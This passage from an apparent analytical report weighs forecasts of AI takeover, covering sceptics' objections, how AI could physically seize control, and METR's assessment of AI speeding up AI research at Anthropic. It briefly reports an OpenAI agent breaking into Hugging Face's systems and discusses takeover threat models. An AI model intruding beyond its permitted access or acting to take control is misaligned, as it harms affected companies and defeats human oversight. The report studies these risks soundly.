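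The paper therefore supports "minor successes" but not "general intelligence". The claim that the method would work on subjective tasks by 2027 was a guess about the future, and no paper from before 2025 could have confirmed it. Putting a link beside a guess makes the guess look like a finding. One careless citation doesn't establish a pattern, but an adviser who intends to rely on a passage should open its links.

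Sceptics misreport the forecasts too. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that *AI 2027* presents humanity's destruction or obsolescence within a decade as almost certain, but people survive in its slowdown ending. Kokotajlo had told the *Times* columnist that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, which is alarming but leaves a 30% chance that it does neither.

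### Community and self-interest

The columnist noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland both had ties to Effective Altruism, a philosophical movement that has warned about AI for years. El Louadi treats the whole thesis as a distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few firms. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he blames the industry for imposing the story of destruction on everyone else. Marcus thinks such forecasts work as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors pay more for a technology that seems about to take over the world.

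Self-interest is a weaker explanation for these forecasts than it seems. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, took Hubinger's estimate as evidence that people at AI companies really hold such beliefs. He objected instead that they have little expertise in how the world works outside their technical field. This is a strong objection to a forecast about wars, supply chains or governments, but a weak one to a forecast about AI research.

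A shared community is a bigger problem for anyone who counts how many experts agree. Hubinger, Irving, Shlegeris and Christiano all work on AI safety, a small field whose members share many of the same arguments, so their four estimates are worth fewer than four independent ones, though nobody knows how many fewer. The critics are not disinterested either. Marcus has written a book about what is wrong with the AI industry, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose arguments come next, are turning theirs into a book.

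### Whether anything could prove them wrong

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen regards claims that AI will destroy humanity as closer to religion than science. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his reasoning premise by premise: claims without testable hypotheses are speculation, extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and the claims about AI have neither testable hypotheses nor such proof. He also thinks it is contradictory to describe an AI as intelligent enough to destroy the world but stupid enough for a bug to derail it. These are compatible if a system's skill is separate from its goals, since it could be very good at pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly.

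Andreessen's point about testing fails because the forecasts give dates that can be checked. The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter, and early in 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone can score each version as long as the old ones stay public, even though frequent revision can look like evasion.

It has more force against the probability of takeover. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 10% and that it is 0.1%. After a year without a takeover, the planner's confidence in the 10% view should become

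(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47%

The probability has barely moved from 50%, and it would still be 26% after ten years in which nothing happened. So if nothing happens by November 2027, that will neither confirm nor refute Christiano's estimate, and it will not show that his critics are right.

### The case against the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, combined several of these complaints in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from 2024. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

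1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so it must be able to explain any probability it relies on.
2. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events (induction), by calculating from a trusted theory (deduction), or by appealing to personal judgement (a subjective estimate).
3. Counting fails, because nothing like extinction through AI has ever happened.
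4. Calculation fails, because nobody has a reliable theory of technical progress and politics.
5. Judgement fails, because estimates differ enormously and no track record can show whose to trust.
6. These probabilities should therefore not guide public policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the duty to justify with a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden people who may not believe in the risk. A ministry that shortens a lease or keeps a staffing plan flexible isn't restricting anyone's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their argument therefore applies to the ministry only when it wants to regulate, and not to the company board.

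People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as *reference classes*, or sets of comparable past events, for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides any evidence about whether superintelligence is possible or controllable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend, and that any such trend would describe today's AI rather than the systems people fear.

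That seems right for the event as a whole, but parts of the chain have precedents. Companies have often had to choose between a safety delay and a competitor's head start, and governments have often had to respond to fast-moving emergencies. Those cases won't give a precise figure, but they could show that an estimate of p₅ is too high or too low.

AI forecasts also have their own track record, with errors in both directions. Marcus recalls promises in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 that chatbots would stop making things up within months. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that AI improved faster on benchmarks than forecasters expected, and that experts underestimated it even more. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release in November 2024. Since products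 have tended to arrive later than predicted and test scores earlier, the right way to adjust a forecast depends on whether its milestone is more like a product or a test score.

A good theory lets astronomers estimate the rate of asteroid impacts too large for anyone to have seen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the nearest equivalent for AI was a comparison between the computing power of AI systems and a guess at that of the human brain.

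The AI Futures Model is a more serious attempt, but nobody has tested it on a past case of AI automating its own development. There is still no theory for calculating the probabilities of the last three links.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in 2022 in which participants tried to persuade one another about existential risks. The median AI expert judged the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 to be 3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.25% and 12%. For *superforecasters*, people with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38% and the upper quartile 1%. Few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Their written reasons included scenarios in which an AI cools the planet to help its computers run faster, or leaves Earth alone because space has more resources.

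Narayanan and Kapoor would rather officials stopped using such numbers. They point to Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. But the example also supports using numbers, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed how worried she was. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that probabilities also let people hold forecasters to account.

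Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal whether they exaggerate rare risks. In their example, forecaster F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. G would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting a better score than G under the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade probabilities. Under the Brier score, another standard method, F would need around a trillion.

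Those totals are so large because F and G answer different questions, and luck in the questions swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. Call G's floor ε. With true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the original example, F's average advantage per question under the logarithmic score is about ε²/4. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. The number of questions needed is then

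N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² ≈ 11 ÷ ε²

For a floor of 1%, that is about 110,000 questions, or about 1,100 if the evaluator asks only about events that G rates at 1%. A cruder check is to take 300 unrelated events that someone rates at 1% each and see whether any happen. If 1% is the true chance of each, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

So a persistent habit of exaggerating rare risks is detectable. But someone who judges rare floods and coups well may still judge AI badly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that good calibration on short, well-defined questions does not guarantee good calibration on long, vague ones. It also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI experts relative to superforecasters. That undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice that, if officials must use one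 group's numbers, they should use the superforecasters'.

Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay with a call to ignore the forecast probabilities, and they also claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. "Likely" is also a probability judgement, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. They reply in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

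Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestone is meaningful. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it unimportant, because the question defined parity by exam results. A superhuman AI researcher is a better milestone by their standard, since it depends on whether a company would rely on the AI for real work, but it is harder to score because outsiders cannot easily see what a company would do.

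### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations and laws gradually adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Slides for a World Bank talk by Narayanan give two examples: self-driving cars took decades because they had to learn on real roads, and electricity benefited factories only after their owners reorganised them.

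On this view, people stay in control, and supervising AI takes up more of their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They recommend *resilience*, which means strengthening defences throughout society so it can absorb many kinds of harm.

Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals and law courts by 2028. It is a weaker reason to doubt the first link, because automating AI research requires changes at only a few companies, and their staff get new models before anyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* acknowledges that jobs and safety need different arguments, the first based on diffusion and the second largely on resilience. Governments have yet to build that resilience, and the paper warns that without heavy investment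 in it, policymakers may have to resort to harsher and less effective measures.

The comparison with electricity raises the reference-class problem again. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post by oliviahelens, objects that the argument jumps from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. If AI is too unusual for the past to supply a probability of catastrophe, the past is also an unreliable guide to how slowly AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they describe only the period before anything like superintelligence, but the forecasters dispute how long that period will last.

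Narayanan has since stated this limit more explicitly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many constraints on its power lie outside the system and better design cannot remove them. In July 2026, Narayanan gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example of a discontinuity was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up its own development.

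He told the audience that he took this possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That may be true of jobs, but in Christiano's quicker route a takeover does not depend on employers adopting anything. A planner can therefore use the normal-technology picture as a default and reconsider it if evidence emerges for the first two links.

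### Could AI physically take over?

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, grants that superintelligence is possible but disputes forecasters' accounts of how it would kill everyone. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that they devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs to the deaths themselves. He thinks they treat the world as a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always wins. He argues that building a machine civilisation would require somebody to haul material across the globe, and that people could notice the preparations for a coordinated worldwide attack.

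Marcus makes a similar point about war. He argues that even an AI with the motive and intelligence to annihilate a whole species would still need a credible way to do it, and he has never seen anyone explain one with any sophistication. He also criticises *AI 2027*'s suggestion that converting 10% of America's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month as naive about what such a conversion involves.

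Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that people can switch off today's AI because it depends on them around the clock for electricity, hardware and maintenance. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gyges blames the break-in on poor supervision and notes that companies have watched their systems more closely since. He writes that an AI that could secure its own power, parts and guards would be worrying, but that nobody is close to building one.

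In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could run its own mines, factories and robots without any human help. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Their dispute is about engineering, so outside specialists in mining, chipmaking and robotics could help to narrow it.

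These objections apply more strongly to some forecasts than others. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, so anyone defending it has to answer Kaveh's objection. Christiano's is for takeover or disempowerment, which an AI might achieve while people still mine the ore and run the power stations, as they do for human dictators. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, governments support the robot build-up, so the AIs have no need to hide it. That answers the objection about detection but not the one about time, since the whole build-up takes only about two years.

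### The sceptics' own forecasts

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) defends what he calls responsible scepticism. He argues that crazy things rarely happen, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. Although he leans towards the sceptics, he knows of no conclusive argument against the forecasters. He thinks the best objections concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction, and that sceptics have to accept that they may be wrong.

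Some sceptics' predictions can already be checked. In 2025, Marcus gave only a small chance to reliable agents that truly advance AI research by the end of that year. He thought it far more likely that such systems would remain demos, still being debugged, "for years". The first prediction is arguable, but the second held for about eighteen months at most, since METR concluded in November 2026 that AI was probably causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Marcus had also said in *Not on the Best Path*, published in Communications of the ACM, that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (The Star, 2025) reports his belief that generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. He gave no date for this, so nobody can say when it would count as wrong.

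Taylor Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* lists predictions for the end of 2027. One was that AI would still not produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". In November 2026, more than a year before the deadline, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This surprised both sides, since the *AI 2027* author who replied to Lunt had agreed with the prediction.

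*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to score. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they aimed to describe the median outcome and had not tried to quantify probabilities. They also described the essay as stating a worldview, not defending a proposition. Their timescale of "decades" is compatible with many outcomes, and their exception for a discontinuity allows for more. By Andreessen's test, their view is less open to refutation than the AI Futures Project's dated medians.

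None of these sceptical works is a peer-reviewed journal article either. Marcus, Gyges and Williams published in newsletters, and Kaveh and Lunt on a web forum. Narayanan and Kapoor published in a newsletter and on an institute's website, and gave an invited talk. El Louadi's paper is a preprint. An organisation that excludes *AI 2027* because it isn't peer-reviewed would also have to exclude almost all of its best-known critics. It would then be relying on its current plan's assumptions about AI, which probably haven't been peer-reviewed either.

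### Where the charge holds

| Link | Where the charge succeeds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Several inputs are educated guesses | Forecasters have a mechanism, companies have data, and anyone can score the dates |
| Progress accelerates to superintelligence | Nobody has tested how far skill at AI research carries over to other fields | Slow adoption elsewhere does not stop a company from improving its own models |
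| The AIs' goals conflict with ours | No theory predicts the goals of systems stronger than any now available | Researchers can test parts of the claim on current models |
| They are able to take control | There is no reference class, few forecasters have the relevant expertise, and the accounts of extinction are thin | Control does not require extinction or a fully robotic economy |
| Nobody stops them | Forecasters have no model of how governments would react | Past emergencies offer some guidance |

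The objection is stronger against the last three links in Christiano's estimate than against his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can compare the one-in-three figure with models, company data and rival forecasts, but the 30% or more that his estimate implies for the last three links rests almost entirely on judgement. A sceptic who replaced that 30% with 3% would lower the yearly risk from 10% to 1%, but would be relying on judgement just as much.

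## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gave outsiders their most detailed look so far at whether AI is speeding up AI research, the first step in the takeover forecasts. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project based its November forecast on this finding. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

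### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team, equivalent to two or three full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not test them, although it saw their scores.

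Most of the team thought that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results, and METR was uncertain how far the gains extend beyond them. AP (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, in a sentence that does not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks.

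The public part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives the main results, which depend heavily on how METR analyses the scores:

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI with other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
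| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval makes the main estimate look firmer than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Different assumptions about difficulty produce the range of 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

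METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 most of the acceleration came from AI. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff had no agreed figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

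### The redactions

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it disclosed where they depended on redacted material. It could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts because, according to Anthropic, this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

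The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the redactions as a hint that the full case is stronger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that METR was implying it had made only the arguments it was allowed to make publicly. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so seeing it might not settle the question.

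A planner can treat the assessment like an auditor's opinion on accounts the public never sees. Its value depends on METR's independence, and METR disclosed several facts relevant to this. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

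Even so, the assessment is better evidence than the company's own public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's policy.

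### From benchmarks to research work

Benchmark scores can rise faster than AI's usefulness to researchers. On 18 November, OpenAI released data from its own workplace on how much its staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, and how many experiments they run (*Research acceleration*, OpenAI, 2026). Agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

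The technology writer Ramez Naam used the same data to find the 33-fold gap between benchmark-based and workplace time horizons for the same OpenAI models. He also estimated that the best models available on 1 September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours if METR's trend were a good guide. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's workplace horizon, he found, also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

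The 46% and the 12 minutes are compatible, because an agent can complete almost half of the three-hour tasks and still fail more than one in five tasks at any length above a few minutes. The 46% figure may be more relevant to a company that checks every result, since even that success rate saves time if failures are quick to spot. The 12-minute figure is closer to what matters for a fully automated laboratory, where nobody checks the results.

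Naam responded to three objections: that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some workplace tasks may be impossible. If 10% of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible, an agent needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 25% are impossible, it can never reach 80%. Impossible tasks would affect a comparison at 50% success less. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it is far ahead, because it has not published comparable data.

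METR's capability update of 20 November points to a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly available models after adding much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier set. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's researchers considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI ability useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer at once. Choosing a research direction is much harder to reward, because people may not know for months whether the choice was good.

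Errors in METR's measurements probably do not explain Naam's 33-fold gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves, but only by a factor of 2.3. The gap more likely exists because workplace tasks are messier than test tasks.

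In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian compared the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a trend measured while horizons were rising from 2 to 30 minutes will expect later doublings too soon.

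### How much faster researchers work

In a September 2026 note, Arvind Narayanan pointed out that delegating tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait a week for it to run. So even a perfect record of what researchers delegate would not show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, approached the question from the other end. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she asked how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the pace of overall progress. Her answer comes in three steps:

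1. Overall progress combines growth in training compute with better software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. For example, if software normally supplies half of all progress, it must triple its pace, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Cotra widened the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.
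2. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for their experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the increase in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the necessary speed-up might be about 10 times.

Cotra noticed that this matched informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, who indicated with emoji that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

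The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli had also found the match persuasive and used a sevenfold speed-up in his explanation of METR's findings, but he changed his mind on 22 November. His measure, *serial labour acceleration*, comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A value of 4 means that a company would be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour. This includes work of any kind, such as meetings and thinking as well as coding.

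Tadepalli calculated that if AI really made Anthropic's researchers work 7 times faster, the company would rather fire 98% of them, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best models. The 98% figure assumes that a team must be four times as large to do twice as much useful work, so working 7 times faster is worth having 7² = 49 times as many people. He doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

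OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. Tadepalli estimates from the published results that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. Losing 40% of the staff leaves 60%, which gives a value of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.3. The computing-power answer gives almost the same value. With a value of 1.3, Tadepalli's model predicts that AI speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%.

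This is a good objection to the figure of 12 but a weaker argument for 1.3. The question compares two generations of AI, so it leaves out what GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Tadepalli expects the true value to be somewhat higher. But for the true value to reach 7, GPT-5.2 would have had to make researchers 5.4 times as fast as they were with no AI, which few people claimed when it was the latest model. The larger uncertainty is whether Anthropic's researchers gain as much from AI as OpenAI's do.

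Surveys have also misled in the other direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but objected in May that the survey provided little evidence for it. It said the sample was too small, the response options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

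A controlled experiment would be better than a survey, but it has become difficult to run. METR's first trial, using data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. Many developers refused to join the second, which began in August 2025, because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably made the measured speed-up too low, since the people who benefit most from AI are likely to stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

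### Other causes of the acceleration

Even if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, something other than AI may explain much of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli pointed out that it had not ruled out faster growth in compute for experiments. Anthropic would have had strong reason to buy more of it, because productive researchers have more ideas to test.

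Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

Suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If experimental compute has stayed on trend, labour must have risen 5.3-fold to satisfy the equation. If labour and compute have risen together, each needs to have risen only 2.5-fold. In that case, labour accounts for about 55% of the gain, and if only 80% of the acceleration needs to be explained by labour and compute, AI's direct share is about 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's direct share below half.

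He inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and had no figures from the company, so his argument shows that METR's 80% could be too high but not that it is. AI would still have indirectly caused the speed-up if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Compute's role matters more for the future than for the past, because if each further speed-up requires more chips, then chip factories and power supplies limit how fast AI can improve itself. Governments could also slow that improvement by restricting computing power for research, a policy Tadepalli favours.

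Another explanation appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts to which the pseudonymous author added a comment on METR's findings. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, by about the same amount, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same training method. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to have caused it.

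This fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. METR thinks their share has since shrunk, but its reasons for thinking so are redacted. A second rise in Anthropic's pace during 2027 would count against the late-training explanation. A steady pace would be inconclusive, because new ideas are getting harder to find, and that could also hold back a speed-up caused by AI.

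Some of the apparent acceleration may also be a single jump. Anthropic's scores rose sharply when it introduced Claude Mythos, a larger kind of model than its Opus series. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up with no change in pace, but says the unreleased models METR included rule this out. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also matches the data quite well. That is still a large acceleration, but closer to METR's 1.4 for all developers than to 1.9.

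Tadepalli also thinks Google DeepMind's recovery is hard to explain if AI assistance now determines which company leads. DeepMind's public models were competitive with those of OpenAI and Anthropic by November, after being well behind six months earlier. Its published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Tadepalli concedes that the other companies may still have a large lead in unreleased models.

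### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

On 12 November, the researcher Tom Davidson warned against treating two conclusions from METR's assessment as one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) found strong evidence that AI may fully automate AI research sooner than people expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence (an *intelligence explosion*).

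An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop that gets stronger even when computing power stays fixed. Suppose an AI gains 10 points on some index of ability, and its extra help with research produces a further gain of 8 points. If each gain is 80% as large as the one before, the total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 points. If each is 120% as large, the gains keep growing until something else limits them. Full automation could come early in either case.

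Davidson divides the loop into three stages and asks what the new evidence reveals about each:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson found this much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in index scores seemed to have produced a large rise in useful labour.
- **More labour increases total research effort.** Experiments need computing power, so extra labour might achieve little by itself. A doubling of the pace rules out the most pessimistic version of this view, but bottlenecks could still appear later.
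- **More research effort produces better AI.** Some recent progress came because improvements had become easier to find, for instance through new training methods. Davidson raised his estimate of this stage slightly.

He added that people who doubt AI's role in the acceleration should raise their estimate of the third stage by more, because they still have to explain why progress got faster. That applies to nostalgebraist's theory, though a training method that helps each company only once would not sustain the loop.

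Davidson's evidence on the second stage assumes that only labour growth had accelerated, not compute growth, which Tadepalli later disputed. If Anthropic also greatly increased its experimental compute, its progress does not show that more labour can speed up research without more chips. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its monthly computing power for experiments since 2024.

Even if the loop works for AI research, it has to produce AI that is better than people at everything else. Tadepalli observes that METR's assessment contains no evidence on this step. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel addressed it on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reply to readers of his essay predicting superintelligence by 2030. One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measurable ones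 that a system cannot game, and creating the data to match.

Patel replied that AI research already has good measures of general ability. Companies can check how well a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data, how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. Learning methods also tend to spread beyond their original purpose. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it is now the design behind language models and is also used to generate images.

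He and a Princeton student compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data improved pre-training (the first, general phase of training) more than better designs did. Most of the gains from data came from improved filtering and from AI-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in medicine or law. If these findings are right, automated researchers could do that work too.

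This is a reasonable answer to the claim that general progress cannot be measured. It answers Tadepalli's point about collecting data in other fields less well, because Patel's comparison covers only public datasets and the first phase of training, so it cannot show how much companies depend on privately commissioned work by doctors, lawyers and engineers. METR's tests of judgement also give some reason for caution, since the models could predict text well but could not yet design a useful evaluation. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but expects that to change within a year of AI becoming good enough at AI research.

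The evidence from November therefore supports the first link in the chain and is relevant to part of the second. It doesn't address the other three, which are the AIs' goals, their ability to take control, and whether anyone would stop them. In Christiano's forecast, it is relevant to the one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year but not to the implied 30% for the later links. A planner who lowers the one-in-three chance to one in ten because of Tadepalli's objections would get a yearly takeover risk of 3%, while raising it to one in two because of METR's findings would give 15%.

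## How well the forecasters have done so far

A planner who can't tell whether the chance of superintelligence within a year is closer to one in ten or one in two may want to know whose earlier forecasts came true. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published forecasts with dates and numbers for years, and so have some of the people who disagree with them. Most of the forecasts that planners can check are about AI's abilities, and nobody has a track record of forecasting takeovers.

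### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score grades each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability f and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

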